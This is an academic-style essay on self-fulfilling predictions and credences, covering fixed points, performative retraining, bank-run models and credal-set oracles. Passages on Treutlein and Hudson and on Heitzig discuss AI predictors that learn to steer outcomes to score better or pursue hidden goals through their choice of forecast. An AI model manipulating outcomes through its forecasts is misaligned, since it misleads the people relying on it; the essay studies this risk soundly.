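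One argument builds on an example from Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the detective's record because they are good when they fit the world. An action is good when it changes the world to fit what we want, but a belief is no better for having changed the world to fit itself.

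On this view, Bob should compare credences using the chance that results from his actual credence. Suppose his credence is 0.3, which makes the chance 0.3. At that chance, his own credence has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a credence of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.7. He therefore has no reason to think any other credence better than his own, and the same is true whatever credence he starts with. For a single claim with a known reaction function, a credence passes this test exactly when it is a fixed point, because under a strictly proper score the credence with the best expected score is the one equal to the chance.

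Konek and Levinstein apply the test to Promotion, Leap and a version of the threshold liar. The table adds the threshold truth-teller and the startup, and uses the Brier score throughout.

| Case | Most accurate if adopted | Most accurate given the chance it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Threshold truth-teller | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Leap | 0 and 1 | every credence |
| Threshold liar | 1/2 | none |
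| Startup | 0 and 1 | 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 |

The threshold liar is awkward for both sides. The sentence is false at a credence of 1/2, so Annie knows that the credence in the middle column is wrong. The accuracy view becomes stranger if we add her credence in the sentence's negation. If she has credence 1/2 in the sentence and 1 in its negation, her total penalty is 0.25. If her credences sum to 1, as the laws of probability require, her penalty is at least 0.5. Carr reports that Caie used such examples to argue that it can be rational to break those laws. Konek and Levinstein say instead that Annie is irrational whatever she does, and they blame the cruelty of her situation rather than their theory.

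Konek and Levinstein also point out that many acts affect how accurate our beliefs will be. Building a particle collider will improve the accuracy of physicists' credences, and reading your sister's diary may improve yours, but epistemic rationality requires neither. If we judge the adoption of a credence by its effects on accuracy, we treat it as another act of this kind, and our judgement is practical even if accuracy is all we want.

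A drawback of their view is that it conflicts with conditionalization, as Carr shows with a case like Leap. Your yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your credence that you will manage it. Before hearing this, your credence that you would manage it, supposing the teacher's claim was true, was 0.5, so conditionalization requires you to adopt 0.5. But to maximise your actual accuracy, you should adopt 0 or 1. Accuracy theorists had claimed to prove that conditionalization always maximises expected accuracy, but their proofs use your credence of 0.5 to rate the alternatives. They therefore assign a credence of 1 an expected inaccuracy penalty of 0.5, although you know that the penalty would be zero if you held that credence.

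Carr argues that a number calculated in this way isn't, in any ordinary sense, the expected accuracy of having the credence. Accuracy theorists must therefore choose whether to count the effects of a credence. If they count them, they can keep the idea that rational belief aims at truth, but they must give up conditionalization and sometimes the laws of probability. If they ignore them, they can keep those rules, but they can no longer use the aim of truth to explain why we should follow them. Carr prefers to ignore the effects, and so rejects Greaves's verdict that only extreme credences are rational, but thinks this choice still needs a justification.

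Konek and Levinstein answer a similar worry with an analogy. To give your partner a gift they want, you could buy socks and slip your partner a pill that makes people want socks. The gift would match your partner's desires better than if you had tried to find out what they would like, but this is the wrong way to achieve a match. Similarly, rational credences achieve accuracy by fitting the world, even if another policy would produce more accuracy.

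Marxen objects that this doesn't follow from the claim that only accuracy makes credences good. Suppose a trader is choosing between a new car and a used car with the same market price, and knows that the new one will lose value once someone buys it. The cause of a car's price isn't part of what makes the car valuable, but a sensible trader still considers how buying the car will affect its price. If accuracy is a goal in the same sense, a sensible believer should consider how adopting a credence will affect its accuracy. The sock example persuades us because we want to please someone as they already are, not just to achieve a match. To use the sock example, Konek and Levinstein need a comparable reason to value fitting one's credences to the world over the accuracy that results. The only reason they give is their appeal to the detective's record.

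Judging states instead of acts also fails to explain the intuition about Friedrich. If he is certain that his day will be terrible, the chance of a terrible day is 1, and his credence fits the world perfectly. Konek and Levinstein's test doesn't require this certainty, but it permits it just as much as a credence of 0.4. To rule out certainty, we would have to give weight to the evidence he had before he formed any credence, as Velleman's critics demand, and that evidence supports 0.4. Marxen notes that in Leap, by contrast, nothing Bob knows in advance favours one credence over another, and the same is true of the threshold truth-teller.

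## The view that stability decides

The accuracy view rejects the startup forecast of 0.8 because 0.1 and 0.9 make the outcome easier to predict. A more practical objection is that small mistakes near 0.8 grow. If the oracle announces 0.79 by mistake, the chance of success is about 0.788, and if it announces 0.81, the chance is about 0.812. An oracle that corrects its forecast to match the chance therefore moves further from 0.8 each time. Near 0.1 and 0.9, the same correction shrinks the mistake. Heitzig says 0.8 works "only precariously". Perhaps, then, a rational credence must be a fixed point to which the forecast returns after a small error.

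### Attracting and repelling fixed points

A fixed point p is *attracting* if nearby credences return to it when we apply f again and again. This depends on the slope of f at p, written f′(p). If x is close to p, then

f(x) − p ≈ f′(p) × (x − p),

so each application of f multiplies the distance from p by about f′(p). The distance shrinks if the slope is between −1 and 1. If the slope is above 1 or below −1, the distance grows and p is *repelling*. In the startup case the slopes are about 0.49 at 0.1, 1.17 at 0.8 and 0.79 at 0.9. Each correction roughly halves an error near 0.1 and removes a fifth of an error near 0.9, but it adds a sixth to an error near 0.8.

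From the baseline of 0.4, successive corrections move the oracle's forecast to 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14, and the sixth brings it within 0.01 of 0.1. From 0.85, the forecast rises slowly, to 0.855 and then 0.859, and takes eleven corrections to pass 0.89. The *basin of attraction* of a fixed point is the set of starting points that lead to it. Here the basin of 0.1 contains every forecast below 0.8, and the basin of 0.9 contains every forecast above 0.8.

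Some require a fixed point to be attracting because real credences vary slightly. People misremember how confident they were, and investors who read "0.8" may repeat it as "about three in four". If everyone then adjusts their credence to the resulting chance, nobody stays at 0.8 for long. The threshold truth-teller with an inexact mind reader is a more extreme case. Its third fixed point, at 1/2, lies on a line with a slope of 50, so a credence of 0.5001 leads to 0.505, then 0.75, then 1.

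This argument assumes that people correct an error by moving to the chance it produced. But someone who knows f and notices that their credence has slipped to 0.79 can go straight back to 0.8. A wobble also doesn't make a credence especially inaccurate at a repelling point. A credence that is off by 0.01 differs from the resulting chance by less than 0.002 at 0.8, compared with about 0.005 at 0.1. The wobble argument predicts where credences will end up, but it doesn't show that 0.8 is irrational for someone who can hold it.

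The method of correction also affects which points attract. In Promotion the slope is −1, which is why full corrections never settle. But if Alice moves only halfway towards the chance, she goes from 0.9 to 1/2 in one step and stays there. In general, moving a fraction a of the way multiplies the distance from p by about

1 − a × (1 − f′(p)).

If the slope is below 1, even far below −1, a small enough fraction makes the distance from the fixed point shrink, but if the slope is above 1, every fraction makes it grow. For the smoothed threshold liar, whose slope at 1/2 is −50, the fraction must be below about 4%. A more careful version of the stability rule would therefore reject only fixed points with a slope above 1, and would keep the single self-consistent credence in Promotion.

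### Several candidates, or none

Even this version allows both 0.1 and 0.9 in the startup case, and both 0 and 1 for the threshold truth-teller, where one full correction takes any credence to 0 or 1. The starting credence determines which one the corrections reach. In the startup case, an oracle that starts from the baseline ends at 0.1 and probably ruins the founder, while one that starts from an optimistic 0.85 ends at 0.9.

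A defender could ask for the *most* stable fixed point instead. In the startup case that is 0.1, whether we measure stability by how close the slope is to 0 or by how wide the basin is. But the width of a basin depends on the scale we use for credences. On the log-odds scale, where certainty is infinitely far away, the basins of 0.1 and 0.9 are both infinitely wide. The slope at a fixed point doesn't depend on the scale, but for the threshold truth-teller it is 0 at both candidates. It is also unclear why faster correction should make a forecast more rational. If it did, the founder's prospects would depend on whether her investors' reactions happen to be less sensitive near 0.1 than near 0.9.

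Leap has no attracting fixed point, because its slope is 1 everywhere and an error neither grows nor shrinks. If the rule requires an attracting point, Bob has no rational credence, even though any credence would be correct. One could reply that Leap is an idealisation. If Bob's chance is instead 0.9 times his credence plus 0.03, the slope is 0.9 and every other credence moves towards 0.3. Even a small influence that doesn't depend on Bob's confidence can therefore single out one credence, but Leap has no such influence.

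### Retraining

Companies often *retrain* their predictive models, repeatedly fitting a new model to recent data and deploying it. The data may partly reflect how people reacted to the previous model. For a single forecast scored by squared error, the best fit to the data that follow a forecast of x is f(x), so with enough data, each retraining applies f again. Researchers call a model "performatively stable" if retraining returns the same model. Every fixed point meets this definition, including the startup forecast of 0.8, even though it repels nearby forecasts.

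In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner proved that retraining converges to a single fixed point from any starting model if ε × β/γ is below 1. Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, β is a limit on how sharply the slope of the penalty changes, and γ is the least amount by which the penalty curves. Retraining two different models multiplies the distance between them by at most ε × β/γ, so if this factor is below 1, each round of retraining brings them closer together.

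For a single forecast and squared error, β/γ is 1 and the factor is the steepest slope of f. The theorem therefore requires the slope to stay below 1 in absolute value everywhere. This means f can have at most one fixed point, because between two fixed points a and b it would rise by b − a, an average slope of 1. If the condition fails, retraining may not converge. In one of the paper's examples, a threshold liar, retraining alternates between 1 and 0.

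*Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Dong, Zhang and Ratliff, 2021) studies gradual retraining with several possible end points. In one example, the chance of an event rises smoothly with the forecast, from 0 when the forecast is 0 to 1 when it is 1. The chance also equals the forecast at about 0.23, where the curve's slope is about 2.2. Forecasts that start below this point end at 0, and those that start above it end at 1. The paper gives conditions under which a model that starts close enough to a good solution will stay near it, but we can't use these conditions to choose where to start.

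*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that, for outcomes that partly depend on something other than the model, the starting point can also stop mattering when the model's influence is strong. Suppose a video platform shows a video more prominently if it predicts a long watch time. The video's quality contributes 10 minutes, and each predicted minute adds another 1.5. Retraining from a prediction of 20 minutes gives 40, then 70, then 115. Hardt's remedy is to penalise large predictions. With a penalty weight of 3, each new prediction is a quarter of what it would be without the penalty. The predictions after 20 are then 10, 6.25 and 4.8, and they approach 4 from any starting point.

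The prediction for a video with twice the quality approaches 8 minutes, so the platform ranks the videos correctly. But when it predicts 4 minutes, people watch for 16. The penalty makes the predictions settle, but not at a self-consistent value. Hardt gives a formula that recovers the original fixed point from two rounds of retraining, though in this example that point is an impossible −20 minutes. The reaction function here is a straight line, so it can't have several separate fixed points, and the result doesn't help with choosing among several when they do exist.

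Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, drops all restrictions on how strongly or abruptly people react, but lets the forecaster randomise. For each forecast it could make next, one suitable algorithm adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those on similar forecasts and cases. It then picks a forecast where the sum is zero. If the sum shows that forecasts have been consistently too high, it picks 0, and if consistently too low, it picks 1. After n rounds, the final forecaster picks one of the rounds at random and uses the forecasting rule from that round. Perdomo proves that the average error on a wide range of tests shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

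This guarantee doesn't select a fixed point, since a forecaster who sometimes announces 0.1 and sometimes 0.9 in the startup case would pass every test. Forecasts that meet it can also be very inaccurate. Perdomo's example is an event whose chance is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. No single forecast is self-consistent, but a forecaster can announce 0.5 half the time and a very slightly higher number the other half. The average forecast then matches the average outcome, but the expected Brier penalty is about 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 have a penalty of only 0.01. Simple retraining also moves towards the middle here, from 0.2 to 0.21 and upwards until it alternates between 0.5 and 0.51, which are nearly the least accurate forecasts available.

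Finding even one fixed point may be impractical for models with many parameters. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, report a recent proof that the task is PPAD-hard when the influence is strong, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. They show how to find a suitable random *mixture* of models instead. The number of models one has to deploy grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and only with the logarithm of the required precision. If the influence is weak enough, the average of the models in the mixture is self-consistent.

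Their basic standard for a mixture is that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. This is much weaker than self-consistency. In the startup case, neither 0 nor 1 is self-consistent, but a forecaster who announces each half the time meets the standard, because the best single forecast would have an expected penalty five times as large on the same data. Farina and Perdomo's algorithm meets a slightly stricter standard.

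### Predictors that ignore their own influence

Treutlein and Hudson analyse predictors that adjust their forecasts to match the chance, but not to make the outcome more predictable. When computing each adjustment, such a predictor treats the chance as a constant, even though the chance will change with the forecast. Programmers call this a *stop-gradient*. Under the Brier score, the adjustment is then proportional to f(x) − x, so it is zero only at a fixed point. A predictor with a stop-gradient can therefore stay at 0.9 in the startup case instead of exaggerating.

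Treutlein and Hudson also describe the set-up as a game. One player chooses a forecast to match an estimate of the chance, and the other chooses the estimate to match the chance that the forecast produces. The Nash equilibria of this game are exactly the fixed points, including 0.8. Gradual learning is more selective. Treutlein and Hudson prove that if the steps are small enough, a predictor that starts near a fixed point with a slope below 1 converges to it. This is the careful version of the stability rule, stated as a result about learning instead of a requirement of rationality.

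A predictor might come to work this way if it were trained on historical data, since its forecasts could not have influenced those outcomes and training would not have rewarded influence. Training on new outcomes can have the same effect if the predictor moves its forecast slightly towards each outcome after observing it. But if developers try out different forecasts and reinforce whichever score best, the predictor learns to exploit its influence. Treutlein and Hudson warn that the incentive to exploit influence can also return, less obviously, when developers compare several learning methods and keep the one with the best total score.

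When someone learns from individual outcomes, the fixed point they approach depends partly on chance. Suppose the king of Mars's adviser starts with a credence of 0.3 that a prisoner will be executed, and after each case moves a tenth of the way towards the outcome. An execution raises the credence to 0.37 and a release lowers it to 0.27. Since the chance of execution equals the credence, the expected credence after the first case is still 0.3. But the actual credence keeps moving, and it can settle only near 0 or 1, where the outcomes hardly vary. It has a 30% chance of approaching 1, in which case the king ends up executing almost everyone. No credence attracts in Leap when we apply f itself, but random outcomes still push this learner to an extreme.

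Prediction markets reduce the incentive to steer by dividing influence among many traders. Treutlein and Hudson consider a market whose forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts, with each trader scored for accuracy. A trader with 1% of the weight has little to gain from steering. In the startup case, such a trader would misreport by only about 0.003 near 0.9 under the Brier score. But the market could just as well settle close to another fixed point.

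Treutlein and Hudson say that the fixed point a stop-gradient predictor reaches depends on its starting point and on the details of the procedure. They see a safety advantage in the predictor not optimising which fixed point it reaches, especially if the only fixed point is safe or most of the fixed points are. This is less reassuring for the founder, because a predictor that starts at 0.4 makes her startup likely to fail even though nobody intended it.

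### Bank runs and other self-fulfilling expectations

Economists face the selection problem whenever people's expectations affect the economy. The standard example is a bank run, which Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modelled in 1983. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. If depositors expect the others to leave their money in, they do the same and the bank survives. If they expect a run, each tries to withdraw first, which causes the run.

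George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja ask which equilibria people could learn. They imagine people who use past data to estimate what will happen, as a statistician would, and whose actions then produce the next data. An equilibrium is learnable if estimates that start near it converge to it. For a single expectation, the condition is that the slope of the reaction function is below 1, as in Treutlein and Hudson's theorem.

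Learnability doesn't rule out bank runs. Suppose leaving money in the bank is worth θ minus the share of depositors who withdraw, where θ measures the bank's strength, and withdrawing is worth 0. If θ is 0.6, all depositors leave their money in when they expect fewer than 60% to withdraw, and all withdraw when they expect more. This is a threshold truth-teller with its threshold at 0.6. Expecting no withdrawals and expecting a complete run are both learnable.

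Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin select one equilibrium by adding small private errors to what each person knows, an approach that Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced. Suppose each depositor starts with little idea of θ's value and then sees it with a tiny private error. Anyone who sees a value below 0 withdraws whatever the others do. Someone who sees a value just above 0 expects nearly half the others to see values below 0 and withdraw, and so withdraws too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly higher values. At the other end, anyone who sees a value above 1 stays, and so does someone who sees a value just below 1.

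The two lines of reasoning lead to the same value, 1/2. A depositor who sees exactly 1/2 expects half the others to withdraw, so staying is worth 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, the same as withdrawing. Almost everyone stays if θ is 0.6 and withdraws if it is 0.4. This holds however small the errors are, as long as they are not zero.

The method depends on the information being private. If the depositors also share a sufficiently precise public estimate of θ, they can predict one another well enough for both equilibria to return. The founder's forecast is public, since every investor reads the same number. The method also needs extreme values of θ at which people would act the same way whatever they expected others to do. The threshold truth-teller has no counterpart to θ, because only the reasoner's credence affects whether it is true.

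### A fixed point that undermines itself later

Reaber also considers a mind reader who measures a person's credence twice instead of once and sets the chance to f(x, y) = |x − y|, where x is the first credence and y the second. If the person keeps the same credence, the chance is 0, so the only self-consistent credence is 0.

But after a first credence of 0, the chance will be |0 − y|, which is y. The person is now in Leap, and any second credence will be correct. If they move to 0.7, the chance is 0.7 and their earlier credence of 0 was too low. Reaber calls a fixed point like this "potentially self-undermining". It actually undermines itself if the person can foresee the move, because they can't rationally hold a credence of 0 while expecting the chance to be 0.7.

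No other first credence works either. If the first credence x is above 0, the second credence y is self-consistent only if x − y = y, so y must be x/2. The chance is then also x/2, which is half the first credence. Someone who expects to be rational at the second measurement can therefore be rational at the first only by having credence 0 and being certain of keeping it.

If any self-consistent credence is permissible, it is hard to see what could justify that certainty, since 0 is no better than 0.7 at the second measurement. The stability rule doesn't help, because no credence attracts in Leap. One could add a rule that people should keep a self-consistent credence unless they get new evidence. Someone who expected to follow this rule could hold 0 throughout and be right both times. The added rule also concerns a kind of stability, but it is about whether a person keeps a credence, not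 whether errors near it shrink. It would permit someone who holds 0.8 in the startup case to keep it.

Reaber finds such cases more troubling in one way than the threshold liar, because |x − y| changes continuously, so there is no jump for an inexact mind reader to smooth away. The example's fixed point is suspicious because it lies at the end of the scale, though Reaber says that other examples have fixed points that all lie strictly between 0 and 1.

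## The view that a rule fixed in advance should decide: the simplest value, or a set

Accuracy and stability are supposed to make one self-consistent credence better than another. A tie-breaking rule can be useful even if the credence it picks is no better than the others, just as a law that everyone must drive on the left is useful even though the left is no better than the right. If the founder's oracle follows a rule fixed before she asked her question, it can't choose a forecast to serve its own purposes. But the rule has to give an answer, and the answer shouldn't change when we describe the same situation in different words.

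### The fixed point nearest 1/2

One such rule is to hold the self-consistent credence closest to 1/2, which leans least towards either side. Reaber considers this rule and its opposite without endorsing either. In Leap, the rule selects 1/2. In the startup case, it selects 0.8, which is 0.3 away from 1/2, while 0.1 and 0.9 are both 0.4 away. Although the rule sounds cautious, an oracle following it would therefore announce the only one of the three forecasts near which small errors grow. The opposite rule leaves a tie between 0.1 and 0.9 in this case, and both rules leave a tie between 0 and 1 for the threshold truth-teller.

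Reaber points out that if we break ties in favour of the higher number, the answer depends on how we describe the case. If a mind reader applies f to your credence in A, we can equally say that they apply 1 − f(1 − x) to your credence x in not-A. Preferring the higher number favours A under the first description and not-A under the second.

In the threshold truth-teller with an inexact mind reader, a steep line replaces the jump, and 1 − f(1 − x) is the same function as f(x). A rule that depends only on the reaction function must therefore give the sentence and its negation the same credence, which must be 1/2 because the two credences have to add up to 1. With a sharp threshold, 1/2 isn't self-consistent, so the rule has no acceptable answer unless it uses the function's value at exactly 1/2.

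Reaber also worries that such rules conflict with learning from experience. Suppose you have faced many of these cases and always ended up at the fixed point nearest 1/2. Before the next measurement, you should expect to end up there again, and it then seems rational to keep that credence when the measurement comes, even if the rule selects the fixed point farthest from 1/2. But by the same reasoning, someone who had always missed every fixed point could rationally miss them all again next time, which seems wrong.

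The nearest-to-1/2 rule also depends on how we divide the possibilities. A credence of 1/2 is neutral between success and failure. If we divide the startup's future into success, sale and closure, the neutral credence in success is 1/3, and the nearest self-consistent forecast is 0.1 instead of 0.8.

Van Fraassen's box factory puzzle has the same source. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we want a credence that the next cube's side is at most half a foot. Spreading our credence evenly over the possible lengths gives 1/2, over face areas 1/4, and over volumes 1/8. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a rational credence shouldn't depend on irrelevant differences in presentation, and that sets of probabilities meet this demand better than single ones.

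### The shortest description

Simplicity could also mean brevity, but each of the startup's three forecasts is the simplest in some reasonable notation. In decimals, they are equally short. As fractions, they are 1/10, 4/5 and 9/10, and 4/5 is the shortest. Engineers who describe reliability by counting nines call 0.9 "one nine", which makes it the simplest of the three for them. On a scale of powers of ten, 0.1 is the simplest.

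Computer scientists measure how briefly a number can be described by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for long strings of data, but it can easily be larger than the difference in length between the shortest programs that print 0.1 and 0.9.

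It is also unclear why a rule should favor brevity. When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simpler one partly because they expect it to predict better. That reason doesn't apply to the founder's oracle, because any of the three forecasts will be correct if the oracle announces it.

### Leaving out what matters only because people expect it to

The economist Bennett McCallum proposed a simplicity rule that counts variables. In models with *rational expectations*, people's forecasts are correct on average, given how the economy responds to them. Often, many patterns of expectation meet this condition. *On Non-Uniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* (McCallum 1981) recommends the solution without effects that occur "only because they are arbitrarily expected to occur".

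McCallum (1999), in *Roles of the Minimal State Variable Criterion in Rational Expectations Models*, illustrates the rule with a model in which people hold less money when they expect inflation. Suppose the central bank increases the money supply by 2% each period. Constant inflation of 2% is then self-consistent. With one of the paper's parameter values, inflation that rises from 3% to 3.25% to about 3.56% is also self-consistent, with the excess over 2% growing by a quarter each period. Under this policy, past inflation affects present inflation only because people expect it to, so the rule selects constant inflation of 2%.

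A rule that excludes explosive solutions would also keep it. The two rules differ if the central bank reacts to past inflation. Suppose it raises money growth by 1.5 percentage points for every extra point of inflation in the previous period. People can then correctly expect either half or three-quarters of any extra inflation to carry over to the next period. The extra inflation dies out either way, so the rule against explosive solutions allows both. McCallum's rule selects one half, because this share shrinks to zero as we gradually remove the bank's reaction, while the other share grows to 1.25.

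McCallum also objects that economists often use a model to find out which policies cause instability, which they can't do if they have already excluded the unstable solutions. *Nonuniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* argues that McCallum's technique is so similar in structure to the usual stability conditions that it fails to give a unique bounded solution whenever they fail to. But McCallum maintains that the technique works even when infinitely many solutions are stable.

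McCallum (2002), in *Consistent Expectations, Rational Expectations, Multiple-Solution Indeterminacies, and Least-Squares Learnability*, reports that in most standard models people can learn the solution his rule selects but not the main alternatives. Evans and Honkapohja give an example where the opposite is true, but McCallum replies that it relies on parameter values that give the model implausible discontinuities.

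A rule that counts variables still depends on language. Kenneth Froot and Maurice Obstfeld found a solution that uses no extra variables but is a nonlinear function of the one variable it does use. McCallum answers that the rule allows only linear solutions and so gives a unique one by construction. But a relationship that is linear in the logarithm of a price is nonlinear in the price itself, so the uniqueness depends partly on which quantities the economist uses to write the model. McCallum adds that nobody has worked out a general version of the rule for nonlinear models.

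The startup's reaction function is a curve, so the rule in this form doesn't apply to it. The idea behind the rule would exclude a policy of announcing 0.9 if it rained that morning and 0.1 if it didn't. Every forecast made under this policy is correct, but the rain affects the startup only through the oracle. The idea would not exclude the constant forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

We can get further by using McCallum's method of removing an influence gradually. Suppose the chance of success after a forecast of x is (1 − s) × 0.4 + s × f(x), where s is the strength of the forecast's influence. When s is 0, the only self-consistent forecast is the baseline of 0.4. As s grows, this forecast falls smoothly, to about 0.32 when s is 0.5 and 0.1 when s is 1. The other two self-consistent forecasts appear only when s reaches about 0.99. The method therefore selects 0.1, but this result depends on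 the baseline. With a baseline of 0.85, it selects 0.9.

### Announcing a set instead of a number

Heitzig's oracle announces a set of probabilities, called a *credal set*, instead of a single number, and a rule determines which set. This is meant to address the worry that an AI system that chooses among self-consistent forecasts could learn to use that freedom for hidden goals, such as making the world easier to predict.

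Others had suggested sets of credences for cases where no single credence is stable. Campbell Moore (2018), in *Imprecise probabilities and undermining scenarios*, recommends imprecise probabilities when any belief you adopt makes you want to change your mind. *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021) applies fixed-point theories of truth to credences and finds indeterminate states that don't undermine themselves. Heitzig, by contrast, uses sets when more than one credence is self-consistent.

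To apply this idea to the startup, we need to know how people react to sets. Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C. A set with one member has the same effect as a single forecast, so f({p}) = f(p). The empty set ∅ stands for a refusal to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline, 0.4. For other sets, Heitzig supposes that people react to the midpoint m and the width w of the set's range:

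f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × f(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

A wide range unsettles people and moves the chance towards the baseline. If the oracle announces the range from 0.1 to 0.9, the chance is about 0.41.

A natural first test is whether the announced set C contains the chance f(C). This test is too weak. Both {0.1} and {0.9} pass, and neither contains a smaller set that passes, so asking for the smallest acceptable set doesn't decide between them. The set [0, 1] always passes but gives the founder no information. The test also ignores what happens if readers take only part of the set seriously.

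Heitzig's replacement is *strong self-consistency*. A set C has this property if

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

A set C is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the chances that could result from readers adopting some subset of C and acting as though that subset were the whole answer. The empty set is a subset of every set, so C must contain the baseline. The set {0.9} fails because its subsets, ∅ and {0.9}, produce 0.4 and 0.9, and 0.4 is not in the set.

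### Why there is a smallest such set

Let F(C) be the set of chances that the subsets of C produce, so that strong self-consistency means F(C) = C. Adding numbers to C keeps all its existing subsets, so F(C) loses no members. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that such an operation has a least fixed point. A set C is *safe* if F(C) is a subset of C.

1. At least one set is safe, because chances never leave [0, 1].
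2. Let M contain the numbers that belong to every safe set. If C is safe, then M lies inside C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. F(M) therefore lies inside every safe set, and so inside M. This makes M safe.
3. Since F(M) lies inside M, applying F again shows that F(F(M)) lies inside F(M). So F(M) is safe too, and M must lie inside it.
4. M and F(M) lie inside each other, so they are equal, and M is strongly self-consistent. Every other strongly self-consistent set is safe, so it contains M.

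Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this argument doesn't require f to be continuous. Similar reasoning gives Kripke's least fixed point.

To find the least set, we start with nothing and apply F repeatedly. In the startup case, the first stages are:

| Stage | Numbers in the set |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 |

At stage 3, for example, the single forecast 0.31 produces 0.23, while the pair 0.31 and 0.4 produces 0.27. The four numbers at stage 3 have sixteen subsets, and each may produce a new number at stage 4.

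The process gets ever closer to 0.1 without reaching it. Heitzig therefore allows only *closed* sets, which include any number that their members approach. The drawback is that the answer may include numbers that readings of it approach but never reach. If f is continuous in a suitable sense, applying F repeatedly then leads to the least closed set.

For the startup, Heitzig's computation gives every number from 0.1 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.4. The set doesn't contain 0.8 or 0.9, because the baseline lies in the basin of 0.1. The gaps between the scattered points multiply when Heitzig uses a finer grid. A founder would find it hard to interpret a forecast that included 0.31 but left out numbers on either side of it.

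Heitzig also offers an *even-handed* variant, which is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. For the startup, this set is [0.1, 0.9]. It treats all three forecasts alike, but gives the founder very little information.

The two variants also differ for the threshold truth-teller. Suppose a set reaches the threshold only if it has at least one member and all its members are at least 1/2. The sentence is then false if you have no credence or a credence of 0, so the baseline is 0 and the least set is {0}. The even-handed set is {0, 1}. In Leap, the least set contains only the baseline, and the even-handed set contains every number from 0 to 1.

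Both variants give {0, 1} for the threshold liar. Having no credence makes the sentence true, a credence of 1 makes it false, and a credence of 0 makes it true again. The set {0, 1} falls short of the threshold, so it makes the sentence true and the result stays in the set.

The method selects the least set mainly because of the baseline. If we didn't count the empty set as part of the answer, {0.1}, {0.8} and {0.9} would each be strongly self-consistent, and the original problem would return. One can doubt whether ignoring an answer completely is a way of adopting part of it, but the method needs this convention to choose between the three sets.

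### From the baseline to an equilibrium

Heitzig removes the gaps by requiring the answer to be an interval, meaning all the numbers between two end points. The least interval has a simple description if two conditions hold:

- The chance changes continuously with a single forecast, and a higher forecast never lowers it.
- The reaction to a set never falls outside the range of reactions to the single numbers in it. Heitzig calls this *no overshoot*.

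Under these conditions, the least interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction reaches when it starts at the baseline. For a startup that meets both conditions and reacts to single forecasts in the same way, this interval is [0.1, 0.4].

The worked example breaks the second condition. Announcing the single forecasts 0.94 and 0.96 gives chances of about 0.928 and 0.938, but announcing the interval between them gives about 0.927. Heitzig's formula still gives [0.1, 0.4] as the least interval, because the interval must contain the baseline of 0.4 and the numbers that repeated correction produces from it, which approach 0.1. The chance also stays within [0.1, 0.4] however that interval is read.

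If the baseline were 0.6, the least interval would be [0.1, 0.6], because a reader who adopted 0.6 would make the chance about 0.54, and repeated correction from there leads down to 0.1. One might prefer an interval from the baseline to the *nearest* attracting fixed point, but that would be [0.6, 0.9], which excludes 0.54.

The method can give a range even when only one forecast is self-consistent. In the variant of Leap where Bob's chance is 0.9 times his credence plus 0.03, that forecast is 0.3. If his chance without a forecast is 0.6, and there is no overshoot, the least interval is [0.3, 0.6]. Every number in this interval except 0.3 is wrong as a single forecast. Heitzig proves that the set shrinks to one number when the forecast has no influence, but that is a much stronger condition than having only one self-consistent forecast.

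### What should someone believe after hearing the set?

Suppose the oracle announces [0.1, 0.9]. An investor who knows the reaction function can calculate that the chance of success is about 0.41. By the Principal Principle, the investor should have a credence of 0.41, not a range of credences. If everyone made this calculation and acted as though the oracle had announced 0.41, the chance would fall to about 0.32.

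Reaber makes this objection to imprecise credences in general. Their defenders usually appeal to situations in which nobody knows the chance, but here the person knows it exactly. The threshold liar is an even clearer example. A reasoner whose credence is the set {0, 1} knows that this set falls short of the threshold and that the sentence is therefore true, so they have every reason to be certain of it.

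Heitzig argues for the set on the grounds that readers may adopt only part of it. The oracle gives them no reason not to, so its answer should remain correct whichever part they adopt. This is a good reason for the oracle to announce a set, but not to hold one as its own credence. The oracle needs a precise estimate of what each possible announcement would bring about, including the 0.41 that follows from [0.1, 0.9]. By announcing that set, it guarantees that the chance will stay within those limits, which it can honestly do while its own credence is 0.41. Readers who take the set to express the oracle's uncertainty will misunderstand it.

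The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the forecast readers adopt is correct. If they narrow [0.1, 0.4] to 0.3, the chance becomes about 0.22, so their forecast is wrong even though the chance is still inside the announced interval. The guarantee also assumes that everyone adopts the same part of the interval, but one investor may read it optimistically and another pessimistically. And the least interval excludes 0.9, the self-consistent forecast that would help the founder most. The even-handed set includes it and lets her and her investors choose.

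The appeal to readers doesn't help with private credences. In Reaber's example, the person whose mind the mind reader measures has no audience to narrow the set. They could narrow it themselves, but then they would have to decide which number to choose, which is the problem the set was supposed to avoid.

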